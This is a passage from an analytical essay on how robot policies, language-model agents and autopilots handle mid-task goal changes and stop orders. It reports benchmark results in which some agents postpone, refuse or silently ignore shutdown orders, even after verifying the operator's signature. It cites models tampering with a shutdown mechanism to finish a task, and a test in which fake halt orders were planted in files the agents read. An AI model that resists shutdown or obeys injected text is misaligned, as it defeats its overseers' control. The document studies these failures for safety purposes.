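In the cup example, this adds recordings in which the arm is halfway to the red cup, the instruction is "blue", and the arm turns toward the blue cup. The picture alone no longer predicts the movement, so the network must keep using the instruction to fit its data. In simulation, the method improved switching by about 10 percentage points. In a real kitchen scene, switching was 2.2 times as successful as with a policy fine-tuned only on demonstrations by human operators.

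The successful steered trials in DERAIL can serve the same purpose. DERAIL retrained π0.5 on them and then tested it without steering. On the earliest switches in the CALVIN-based benchmark, success rose from 23.3% to 57.1%, compared with 32.5% after retraining on an equal number of unsteered successes. On later switches that the retraining had not covered, success rose from 5.8% to 23.8%, so the policy had learned something more general than the examples, though it still missed about three in four of these switches.

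*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach for robots that navigate. It uses existing recordings to generate other instructions that somebody could have given from a similar view, along with the actions that would carry them out. The training data then pairs one situation with several commands, without new demonstrations. This improved how well the robots followed instructions. However, convincing alternative actions are easier to generate for turning left at a corridor than for letting go of a half-lifted bowl, and Chen, Tian and colleagues point out that the method does not extend directly to long tasks in which a robot handles objects.

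Chen, Hou and colleagues address the opposite ambiguity by pairing one instruction with scenes that require different movements. Their training raised π0.5's average success from 36% to 59% when objects had swapped places. On a physical arm, it raised success with objects in new positions from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials. They did not test changes of goal in mid-task. When they mirrored scenes from front to back, the correct movement changed but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Training scenes that require different movements therefore need to differ in ways the policy can perceive.

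### From robot arms to aircraft

The experiments on mid-task changes all used real or simulated robot arms, so applying their results to a learned flight policy is an inference. In an ordinary autopilot that uses the altitude hold equation, raising the selected altitude by 100 feet always changes the elevator command by the same amount, whatever the aircraft is doing. In a learned policy, the target affects the output only where training made it useful. Close to the wine bottle in DERAIL, the instruction's effect inside π0.5's action section had shrunk to about a fifth. Replacing the equation with a network would therefore remove the guarantee, which even the simplest autopilot provides, that a new target always changes the command.

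Suppose developers trained a policy on recorded approaches, each of which used one runway throughout. Twelve miles out, aircraft bound for either of two parallel runways are in much the same place, so the policy has to use the runway the pilot entered. Two miles out, every recorded aircraft lined up with the left runway lands on it, so the policy can rely on position alone. If the pilot then switched to the right runway, the policy would be in the same situation as the arm beside the red cup. If the results carry over, it would follow a change made early but miss one made late, when the crew has least time to notice. A test that changed the runway only at twelve miles would not reveal the problem.

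The remedy should carry over as well. Real flights include late runway changes and abandoned approaches, which are natural examples of switched episodes. They would help only if developers kept them in the training data and recorded the new command at the moment the crew received it. Labeling the whole flight with the final runway would hide the switch, and labeling it with the original runway would train the policy to disobey.

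An aircraft also has less margin for error than a robot arm, which loses a few seconds if it hesitates between two cups. If an aircraft drifts between two approach paths, it may be heading towards other traffic.

These experiments tested new goals and one kind of stop order, but not vetoes. Vetoes may be harder for these policies to follow. If an instruction works by retrieving a familiar movement, as Chen, Hou and colleagues suggest, then "do not pick up the red cup" might retrieve the movement for picking it up, because it contains most of the same words as the instruction to do so.

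## How language-model agents respond to new goals and stop orders

Pressing a disconnect button cuts the autopilot off from the controls without the autopilot having to interpret anything. A *language-model agent*, however, usually has to read an order and act on it. The agent is a language model plus the ordinary software around it, called the *harness*. The harness gives the model a long text containing its instructions, the task and a record of the work so far. The model writes the next action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text. If somebody changes the task partway through, the new order normally goes into the same text.

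Suppose an agent is repairing a payroll program, and a message telling it to stop appears below the latest test results. The agent has to notice the message among thousands of lines of code. It also has to work out who sent it, since a line in one of the program's files could say the same thing. If it decides the message came from its operator, it still has an earlier instruction to repair the program, and its next action depends on which instruction influences it more. Whichever of these steps fails, the operator sees the agent try the repair again.

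The operator can also kill the process that runs the agent, which is the true equivalent of the disconnect button and needs no cooperation from the model. But killing it could leave the payroll half converted, and doesn't let the operator give the agent something else to do. *Revisable by Design* (2026) observes that in common agent designs the user's role ends once the task is set, and that none of the frameworks it reviews lets a user insert a new goal during a run. Even if one did, the agent could not undo an irreversible action.

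### New goals in the middle of a web task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested changes of goal with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. A simulated user starts with a flawed request and later sends a message that adds a missing detail, corrects a mistake or withdraws a condition. The message arrives after the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it took when it had only the flawed request. The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended as the user finally wanted, first without the message and then with it.

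| Model | Detail added | Mistake corrected | Condition withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

Messages that correct a mistake give the clearest evidence that the agents can change course, because the agents almost never reached the right result without the correction. The agents also tended to adapt quickly or not at all. When the message added a detail, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks by the tenth action after the message and only 55% by the thirtieth.

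In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. It left the old starting point in the map's search form and reported times for the wrong journey. An agent that succeeded on the same task went back, edited the form and had the site recompute the route. An agent given a new goal in the middle of a task therefore has to find and undo whatever it has already done for the old one.

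Zou and colleagues didn't report how the agents did when they had the full request from the start, so the failures include tasks that an agent could not have done anyway. They also conclude that smaller models do worse when the message comes late. This needs checking because their published figures for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on every website at three of the four interruption points, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The larger models showed no common trend. Opus did better when the message came 80% of the way through than at 20% (57% against 47%), and Sonnet did slightly worse (42% against 47%).

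### Old requests that keep their influence

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, used newer models to make the missing comparison. The test set of their benchmark, IntentFlux, has 125 tasks in areas such as coding, arithmetic and database queries. Each model receives the final request in a single message and, separately, through a dialogue in which the user replaces some details and withdraws others. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks from the single message but only 18% from the most heavily revised dialogues. GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 22%, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 63% to 26%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 58% to 20%. The other four models lost about as much.

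The tasks were the same in both conditions, so their difficulty can't explain the loss. The length of the dialogue can't explain it either. The average score was 0.78 for the single message, 0.47 for the revised dialogue, and 0.73 for a control dialogue with just as many turns but no changes to the request.

Zhang and colleagues then gave a model the correct final list of requirements along with the old dialogue. Its average score rose from 0.37 to 0.55, still far below 0.78. Losing track of the current request therefore explains only part of the problem. The old dialogue apparently still affects the answer even when the model has the correct list, much as a robot arm's position can outweigh a new instruction.

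In most of these tests, the revisions came before the model had acted, so the results provide little evidence about undoing work. In a smaller test with live tools, the loss was about 0.1 on the scoring scale, and it was no longer visible when the user restated the whole request at the end. Restating the request is an easy precaution for anyone redirecting an agent. *AdaPlanBench* (2026) found a related weakness in household planning tasks, where agents often produced plausible first plans but struggled to revise them as constraints accumulated, especially constraints from the user.

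### Unable or unwilling

A model that fails to act on an update may be unable to use it, or may not accept it as a real instruction. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, provide the best evidence for telling these explanations apart. They interrupted *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, while the models were still working on mathematics and programming problems. The main tests covered Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, with further tests on larger and smaller Qwen3 models, GPT-OSS-120B, Nemotron 3 Nano and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. When an update changed the problem late in the working, accuracy fell by as much as 60%.

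They describe three kinds of failure:

- *Reasoning leakage* follows an order to stop thinking and answer. The model closes its working but carries on reasoning inside the answer, which can become ten times as long as usual.
- *Panic* follows an order to hurry. The model drops its reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B did this in about 30% of attempts at competition mathematics when the order came early, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B did it in about 53%.
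- *Self-doubt* follows a change to the problem. The model questions whether the update is right and often continues with the original problem. Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates to self-doubt.

In one programming problem, for example, a jury awards scores from 0 to *y*, and the update raises the minimum score to 1. The model notices the update, then goes back and forth between the two ranges, although it had been told to expect and use updates.

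Wu and colleagues then added a short passage after the update, written in the model's voice, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems, so the models had been able to use the update but had failed because they did not treat it as authoritative. On competition mathematics and programming, the passage eliminated only part of the loss, so the models probably also had trouble reworking a half-finished solution.

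In these cases the models were unwilling to accept the update because they doubted its source, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they had a stake in the original problem. Their doubt was partly reasonable, since the update appeared in the middle of the model's own working, where users don't normally write. When Wu and colleagues sent it as a new user message instead, the models did better than with the bare update.

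Outsiders can't edit the reasoning of closed commercial models, so the researchers could only approximate the test on GPT-5.4-Mini. They turned off its built-in reasoning and had it write out its reasoning in its answer instead. The same three failures appeared, but the model performed well below its normal ability in this setup.

The passage that removed the doubt contained no proof, so it would presumably make a forged update more convincing too. An agent meant to follow only its operator needs a way to check where an order came from.

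### Stop orders with a signature

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) built such a check into a test of stop orders. Its co-authors include Elliott Thornley, who proposed the agents with no preference about how long they run. The test takes a recording of an agent at work, cuts it off at some point, inserts an order to stop and asks the model under test for the next reply.

Each order carries a *cryptographic signature*, a code that only the holder of the operator's secret key can produce. The harness gives the agent a way to recognise the operator's key in advance. On receiving an order, the agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or have the harness check the signature before deciding. Postponing, refusing and continuing the task all count as non-compliance. The harness blocks any further work the agent proposes, so the test measures only what an agent would try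 to do next.

There were six versions of the order:

- a plain request to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a production failure that needed the computing resources
- a scheduled shutdown
- a cancelled task
- a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget for text

The researchers took 50 recordings from each of three settings and inserted each version at ten points in every recording. They tested seven models this way, for a total of 63,000 tests. The settings were SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which contains recorded sessions between working developers and a coding agent. The table gives the percentage of non-compliant replies.

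| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Most models stopped nearly every time, and the exceptions varied by setting. Qwen's rate of not stopping was 13 times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. The two settings also used different reply formats and scoring rules, so the tasks may not explain all of the difference.

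These rates make the agents look slightly more dependable than they were, because Biyani and colleagues count empty, garbled or otherwise undecided replies as neither stopping nor non-compliance. An operator who needs the agent to stop would care about any failure to do so, whatever the cause. The agents stopped in 96.8% of replies on SWE-bench, 90.3% on Terminal-Bench and 96.7% on SWE-chat. DeepSeek stopped in only 71.5% of the Terminal-Bench tests.

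Most non-compliant agents on the two benchmarks proposed the next step of the task without saying that they were postponing or refusing. Monitoring software that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

### What happens without the signature

The researchers had earlier run the same orders on the two benchmarks without signatures or any means of checking them. Non-compliance was much higher for several models than in the signed tests. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate was 47.5% rather than 11.7%, Kimi's was 29.1% rather than 3.9%, and Fable 5's was 23.0% rather than zero.

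The comparison with the signed tests overstates the effect, because only the unsigned tests counted undecided replies as non-compliant. The next table avoids that problem by comparing how often each model stopped on Terminal-Bench. Its last column covers a different test, in which the researchers planted the overseer's emergency halt in files and query results that the agent read during its task. Stopping was the wrong response in that test, because text in a data file has no authority over the agent.

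| Model | Stopped for a signed order | Stopped for an unsigned order | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |

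On this measure, Kimi, Fable 5 and Qwen still stopped much more often with the signature, but DeepSeek stopped more often without it. The signed tests required a more elaborate reply, and a fifth of DeepSeek's replies there were undecided, so it may have had trouble with the format. On SWE-bench the signature mattered less, and no model's stopping rate changed by more than about seven percentage points.

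The last two columns show why obedience alone is a poor measure of an agent. Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6-Sol nearly always stopped for a real, unsigned order, but they were the easiest to stop with a planted one. Qwen never obeyed a planted order, but it ignored almost half of the real ones. Without a way to check the source, a model that trusts such messages more will ignore fewer real orders and obey more planted ones. DeepSeek did fairly well on both, though 32 trials per model is a small sample.

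A signature could in principle remove this trade-off, but it doesn't protect an agent that stops without checking it. GPT-5.6-Sol successfully checked the signature in just 7% of its signed Terminal-Bench tests, yet it stopped in nearly all of them. The researchers planted false orders only in tests without the check, so it is unknown how well the check would have protected the other models.

Of the 502 non-compliant replies in the unsigned tests, 385 (77%) contained no decision to stop, postpone or refuse. Biyani and colleagues describe these agents as continuing the task, although their counting rule would also include any garbled replies. The wording of the order made a large difference. In the unsigned Terminal-Bench tests, the non-compliance rate was 31.1% for the warning about the text budget and 3.1% for the overseer's emergency halt, even though both ordered the agent to terminate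 immediately. At least some agents took the budget warning as a reason to finish quickly.

The researchers also gave the plain, unsigned request to 19 models on SWE-bench. Fifteen failed to stop in at most 10% of the tests, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, which stopped every time. Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44%, even though it is a recent model.

### What the agents gave as their reasons

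Biyani and colleagues used another language model to label the reason each non-compliant agent gave in the signed tests. The figures are percentages of the labelled replies in each setting.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| The order looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
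| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Takes the order as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

Some of this non-compliance is confusion. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of the plain requests to stop, its worst result in that setting. Qwen accounted for nearly all of the non-compliance with that request, and in almost half of the labelled cases the agent had agreed to stop but chose the wrong option.

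Suspicion is a better reason in principle, since an agent should be wary of orders that appear among its test results. But these agents had a way to check, and few of the suspicious ones used it. Most of the suspicion on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, and it became less common later in the recordings. Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% for orders inserted near the start to 2.9% for those near the end. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% to 6.1%, and across all the models, claims that the work was nearly done became more common towards the end.

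Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that none of these labels establishes a motive. A language model's explanation is itself generated text and may have little to do with what caused the behaviour. The labelling model's input indicated that the agent had not stopped. It answered eight yes-or-no questions about each reply, and a fixed rule reduced its answers to a single reason, even where several applied. The model labelled only non-compliant replies. Agents that stopped may have mentioned unfinished work just as often, in which case mentioning it would not explain why others did not stop.

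### Ignoring or resisting

Agents that fail to follow a new goal are best described as ignoring it. In InterruptBench and IntentFlux, the revisions helped the agent do what the user would finally judge it on, so it had nothing to gain by keeping to the old request. The self-doubt that Wu and colleagues found is also a form of ignoring, and its cause is identifiable because vouching for the update restored much of the lost accuracy.

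An agent that continues its task after a stop order without mentioning the order is harder to classify. It would propose the next step whether it had failed to take in the order or had chosen to disregard it, so a single reply isn't enough to tell which happened.

The likeliest cases of resistance are those in which an agent confirmed the operator's signature and still didn't stop. This happened in roughly 300 of some 40,000 replies that followed a successful check, or less than 1%. More than half of these cases came from SWE-chat. In four-fifths of the SWE-chat cases the agent chose to postpone, and an unknown number of those agents had agreed to stop. The researchers kept 62,000 replies from the signed tests, with or without a successful check, and in about 250 of them the agent openly put the task ahead of the order.

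The cancelled task indirectly tests whether some agents resist stop orders because they want to finish the task. The cancellation order stated that nobody would use the agent's changes, so such an agent should no longer have a reason to continue. This order produced the lowest non-compliance in all three signed settings. On Terminal-Bench the rate was 1.1%, compared with 6.4% for a scheduled shutdown, which did not affect the value of the work. This is what one would expect if some agents carried on for the sake of the task. But the orders also differed in tone and in who seemed to be speaking, and the plain request, which gave no reason, had a rate of only 1.7%. A more direct experiment would keep the wording the same and change only whether the work still mattered.

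Even a clear result there would cover only part of resistance. The agents in these tests were pursuing tasks they had just received in writing, so the results don't cover goals that a model might have acquired in training. The agents also had no way to prevent the order before it arrived, and an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would score as fully compliant in ShutdownMod. Biyani and colleagues cite an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that comes much closer to testing resistance, in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task.

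## Which inputs should count as a command

A language-model agent that stops because of a line planted in a data file has followed a command its operator never gave. Autopilots have failed in similar ways. Some yielded to pressure on the controls that nobody meant as a command. Another carried out a command that should not have been given.

### Eastern 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the green light for its nose wheel failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, flew west over the Everglades and engaged the autopilot while they looked into the problem. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the only fault was that both bulbs in the light had burned out.

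A pilot could release this autopilot's altitude hold by pushing or pulling on the control column with 15 pounds of force. The autopilot then stayed engaged, but in control wheel steering, the mode behind the tail scrape of 1976. In this mode the autopilot kept the nose at a constant angle but no longer held an altitude, so a reduction in thrust would make the aircraft sink.

A little under five minutes before the crash, the captain told the flight engineer to go below and check the wheel by eye. At that moment the flight recorder registered a slight downward jolt. The NTSB thought the captain might have released the altitude hold by leaning on the column as he turned to speak. It inferred this from the timing, but the recorder data do show that the aircraft spent its last 288 seconds in control wheel steering. The descent began about two minutes after the jolt, when one or both pilots started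 to reduce thrust, probably because the airspeed was higher than they wanted.

The crew had few clues, because the autopilot's engagement lever did not move and no disconnection warning appeared. A light on the panel went out, and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' displays. In some circumstances even the "ALT" display could be wrong, because the aircraft had two mismatched pitch computers, one releasing at 15 pounds and the other at 20. A push between those two values could clear "ALT" from the captain's display and leave it on the first officer's. The NTSB believed the crew was using the 20-pound computer, in which case the mismatch played no part.

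A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet too low, but nobody reacted. A controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar and asked how things were coming along. His display sometimes showed false altitudes for a few sweeps, and the crew replied with a request to turn back to the airport, which reassured him. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Of the 176 people on board, 101 died.

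The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments, which seems right, since all three crew members had spent four minutes dealing with a light bulb. But Eastern's procedures also barred pilots from flying in control wheel steering. Crews could still enter the mode by accident, and they had little chance to learn how light a touch would change the aircraft's attitude.

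### Aeroflot 593

On 22 March 1994, an Airbus A310 was cruising over Siberia on its way from Moscow to Hong Kong. The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308* (1994) describes how a relief captain let his 13-year-old daughter and then his 15-year-old son sit in his seat. The captain turned the autopilot's heading knob so that the aircraft would bank while a child held the wheel. The boy asked whether he could turn the wheel himself, and his father said yes.

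As the autopilot tried to level the wings after the turn, the boy was holding his wheel slightly to the right. The investigators concluded that the co-pilot was holding the other wheel. When their combined force reached 11 to 13 kilograms (24 to 29 pounds), a clutch disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft.

The clutch released only the roll control. The autopilot kept holding the altitude, and the displays kept showing the mode the captain had selected. The aircraft had no light or sound to indicate the release. In pitch, however, a force of more than 15 kilograms disconnected the autopilot completely and set off an alarm. That happened about 45 seconds later, when the aircraft was already diving.

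The investigators believed that an experienced pilot holding the wheel alone would have felt the clutch disengage. Because the force was divided between two wheels, the co-pilot could attribute the change to the boy. The bank then increased too slowly for anyone to feel it. The boy was the first to notice that the aircraft was turning and asked why, and the pilots decided that it was entering a holding pattern.

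Beyond 45 degrees of bank, the autopilot could no longer hold the altitude, but it kept raising the nose and brought the wing close to a stall. The captain, standing behind his seat, shouted to hold the column. The co-pilot understood this as an order to level the wings and turned his wheel hard left. The boy may have taken it literally, since his wheel stayed near the centre for three or four seconds. By then, the position of his wheel made little difference to the roll. The aircraft stalled and spun, and all 75 people on board died.

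The Russian Ministry of Transport listed the captain's decision to let his son fly first among the causes. It also faulted the autopilot's silent release, citing a Russian airworthiness standard that required a noticeable signal if accidentally moving the controls could switch off the automation. The autopilot had treated 12 kilograms of force as a pilot taking over, but the people applying that force didn't know they were taking control.

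### Thresholds, buttons and alarms

Raising the force needed to release the autopilot would prevent some of these accidents and cause others. At Nagoya, the first officer was pushing on the column on purpose, but no amount of force on it would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode near the ground.

As an invented example, suppose that over many flights pilots lean on the column 20 times by accident and push it 20 times deliberately. Crews miss half of the accidental releases without an alarm and 1 in 100 with one.

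| Release force | Accidental releases | Deliberate pushes ignored | Unnoticed accidental releases, no alarm | Unnoticed accidental releases, with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pounds | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 35 pounds | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Raising the threshold from 15 pounds to 35 cuts unnoticed releases from 5 to 0.5 but loses five real commands. Keeping it at 15 pounds and adding an alarm cuts unnoticed releases to 0.1 and loses no commands. On these figures, the designer should add the alarm before making the column any stiffer.

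A dedicated button avoids much of the problem because it has only one meaning. Pressure on a column could mean that the pilot wants to descend, that the autopilot has gone wrong or that somebody bumped it while reaching for something. The disconnect button on the control wheel is hard to press by mistake. On the A310, pilots also used it to acknowledge a disconnection that had happened some other way. The co-pilot of flight 593 never pressed it, so the alarm repeated every three seconds until the end of the flight.

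One alarm can also block another. On that flight, the warnings for altitude and autopilot disconnection had priority over the stall warning, which therefore sounded five seconds late and lasted only four seconds. A designer who adds a signal for every accepted command has to decide which other signals the new signal may block.

### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew the Airbus A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. France's accident investigator, the BEA (2016), reconstructed the flight from its recorders. A heavier control column or a louder alarm would not have saved the flight, because the person giving the commands was a qualified pilot who intended the crash.

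The aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet from Barcelona to Düsseldorf when the captain left the cockpit. About half a minute later, the selected altitude was changed to 100 feet, the lowest value the controls allowed. The autopilot entered a descent mode that a pilot engages by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob, and the engines went to idle. Over the next four minutes, the co-pilot also raised the selected speed, eventually to the maximum. The autopilot stayed on and followed the selected altitude and speed until the aircraft hit the ground, ten minutes after the first change.

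Controllers called repeatedly and got no answer. Someone outside the cockpit used the door buzzer and the interphone, then knocked, and finally struck the door violently. The recorder also registered movements of the co-pilot's stick in the last two minutes, but they were too small to disengage the autopilot, so they had no effect on the flight path.

The cockpit door lock gave commands from inside the cockpit priority over commands from outside. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code, which unlocked the door for five seconds if nobody in the cockpit responded within 15. But a pilot inside could move a switch to LOCK, which overrode the code and disabled the keypad for five minutes. This makes sense if a hijacker has forced the code out of a flight attendant, but it assumes that the danger is always on the cabin side.

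The co-pilot's authority to fly also depended on his health, because his medical waiver was to lapse if an earlier depression returned. Twelve days before the crash, a doctor had signed him off work for 19 days, but Germanwings never received the certificate. In computing terms, his credentials should have been *revoked*, or cancelled before their normal expiry, but the people who could have kept him off the flight never received notice. An input that checked only identity would still have accepted him.

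There was also an earlier sign, on the outbound flight that morning. While the captain was out of the cockpit, someone set the selected altitude to 100 feet for three seconds and later returned to that value several times. The aircraft was already descending on a controller's instructions, and in the mode then engaged, the setting didn't change its path. The aircraft transmitted the selected altitude by radio, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it.

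### When authorised people disagree

Aircraft have other ways of ranking people besides a lock. The A310's two control wheels had a mechanical link, so each pilot could feel some of what the other was doing. The A320's two sidesticks do not move together. If both pilots use them at once, the flight computers add the inputs, up to the limit of a single stick. Suppose one pilot steers 10 degrees left to avoid a storm cloud and the other steers 10 degrees right. The inputs sum to zero, so the aircraft flies into the cloud, which neither pilot wanted.

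When both pilots move their sticks at once, the A320 gives a voice warning, "dual input". Each stick has a button that cuts out the other stick while held down, and a voice announces which side has priority. If both pilots press their buttons, the last to press gets control. That rule produces a single command quickly, but not necessarily from the better pilot. Crews are supposed to agree beforehand who is flying. The captain of flight 593 left his seat without formally handing control to the co-pilot, so even before his son touched the wheel it was unclear whose inputs should count.

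Air traffic controllers and airlines rank differently because neither is connected to the autopilot. A controller can order a descent and an airline can ask for a diversion, but only a pilot can carry out either one, and the pilot in command may depart from a controller's clearance in an emergency. This protects the aircraft from mistaken instructions and from impostors on the radio, but it also left the controllers at Marseille unable to stop flight 9525. Controllers and airlines can still supply information, though they often supply too little. After Eastern 401, the NTSB recommended that the FAA consider procedures for controllers to help crews when the controllers notice a marked change in an aircraft's altitude.

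### The uninterruptible autopilot

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, some engineers proposed removing command from everyone on board. Evans (2001), in *Safety in Avionics*, described an idea then under discussion that would let pilots lock out their own controls and leave the aircraft to land under direction from the ground.

Brown, Cameron and colleagues (2004) developed a similar idea in detail in *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*, a patent application assigned to Boeing. They note that a pilot behind an armoured door can still open it, and might do so if a hijacker threatened a passenger. An armed guard might give way for the same reason, or several attackers might overpower him. They propose removing any human decision that such threats could influence. A hijacker can't gain anything by threatening a pilot who can't comply, provided the hijacker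 knows that.

The system would work in this order:

1. Somebody on board presses a switch, a sensor detects an attack, or a remote operator sends a signal.
2. The system disconnects the cockpit controls and draws power through a path that bypasses the circuit breakers accessible to people on board.
3. It notifies the ground that it is engaged.
4. It flies the aircraft to a landing site, following stored instructions or commands from the ground, and can keep away from populated areas.

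Flight International reported that Boeing had received a US patent for an autopilot system that nobody on board can disengage once it is activated. The article described force sensors on the cockpit door as one trigger and listed government agencies such as the CIA among those who might activate the system remotely.

For a pilot, the most obvious objection is that the system might engage by mistake. If a heavy trolley hit the door hard enough to trip the sensor, the crew would lose control of the aircraft by accident, as the Eastern crew lost their altitude hold, but noticing the problem would not help them. A failure after engagement would be worse. The crew that saved the Lion Air 737 the night before it crashed did so by cutting power to the trim motor, and a protected power supply is meant to prevent that kind of intervention.

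Another objection is that an attacker who could imitate an authorised operator over the ground link would not need to board the aircraft, and could perhaps attack several at once. The Canadian patent, also titled *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*, covers a dedicated communications link. Keeping this link separate from the aircraft's other traffic makes interference harder, but the system would still have to establish who was transmitting.

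Flight 9525 is the best argument for the design. A controller first questioned the aircraft's altitude more than seven minutes before impact, which might have been long enough for somebody on the ground to take over. The blows on the door, which began 96 seconds before impact, might also have tripped a force sensor. So the system might have saved that flight, but only by giving people on the ground power over every equipped aircraft, and somebody could steal or misuse that power. Cockpit crews are very trustworthy, so this would have been a bad trade unless the ground link were far more trustworthy than the average crew.

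Google Patents lists the Canadian patent as expired. A patent is not evidence that anyone has built the system, and no airliner is publicly known to have entered service with it.

A rival proposal, *911 Autopilot*, would have kept command in the cockpit but required a password to disengage the autopilot, and perhaps also a fingerprint, a voice check or the consent of both pilots. A ground controller could override the password in an emergency. These checks would have kept the boy on flight 593 from disengaging the autopilot only if they also covered the clutch. They would not have stopped the co-pilot of flight 9525, who left the autopilot engaged and gave it a new target. The checks could also fatally delay a crew with only seconds to act, and a rule requiring both pilots' consent fails when one of them is unconscious.

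### Whom an agent should obey

Soares and colleagues defined corrigibility in relation to an agent's programmers, which leaves open what the agent should do if the programmers disagree or a thief has their password. The aviation cases suggest that a designated channel, whether in an aircraft or an AI agent, needs authentication to establish that the sender is entitled to give the command, and a way to cancel that entitlement. It also needs a threshold that separates commands from accidents, and feedback so that everyone involved knows what the system has accepted and what it is still doing. The A310 gave no such feedback when it released the ailerons and kept control of the altitude.

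Biyani and colleagues used cryptographic signatures to authenticate stop orders, but a signature shows only that an order was signed with a particular key. The signature is still valid if the operator signed the wrong order, if the key belongs to an employee who left last week, or if the key's rightful holder wants to do harm.

The off-switch example gives a rough idea of how much that last possibility matters. There, the automation averaged 4 points by acting alone and 9 by deferring to a pilot who always decided correctly. Now let *m* be the chance that the person holding the channel is malicious, and *L* the average loss that person would cause. Deferring yields

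*9(1 − m) − mL*

which is better than 4 as long as *m* is below *5 / (9 + L)*.

If the person can only allow or forbid the approach, a malicious person does no more harm than a pilot who always decides wrongly. *L* is then 5, and the limit is the same 36% as for pilot error. If the person can also choose a new target, *L* might be 10,000, and the limit falls to about 0.05%. Airline pilots are surely well below even that limit, but users of a widely available AI agent may not be, and they would be harder to vet.

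Designers have reason to accept vetoes and stop orders from more people than they allow to set new goals. An office worker who sees a software agent deleting the wrong files should be able to halt it, even without the authority to tell it what to delete next. This rule has limits. A false stop order can be used to attack an agent doing something urgent, and stopping is not a safe default in the air, where Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 descended after its autopilot stopped holding altitude.

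The formula also shows two ways to make obedience safer. Vetting, revocation and a second person's consent all reduce *m*. Limits on what anyone can order reduce *L*, but only if they cover the harm in question. Envelope protection, for example, limits an aircraft's speed, attitude and load, but it may not prevent a steady descent into a mountain, which can stay within all those limits.

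## When the automation keeps the last word

Envelope protection limits what a pilot can command, so it sometimes blocks a command from a pilot who is healthy, qualified and entitled to give it. The FAA's human factors standard allows this where the user has too little time to decide. A pilot may have only a second or two before a wing stalls or the aircraft hits the ground, and may be startled, disoriented or unconscious, while the computers measure the relevant quantity many times a second. Blocking the command can be justified then, provided the measurement is right.

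### Hard limits and soft limits

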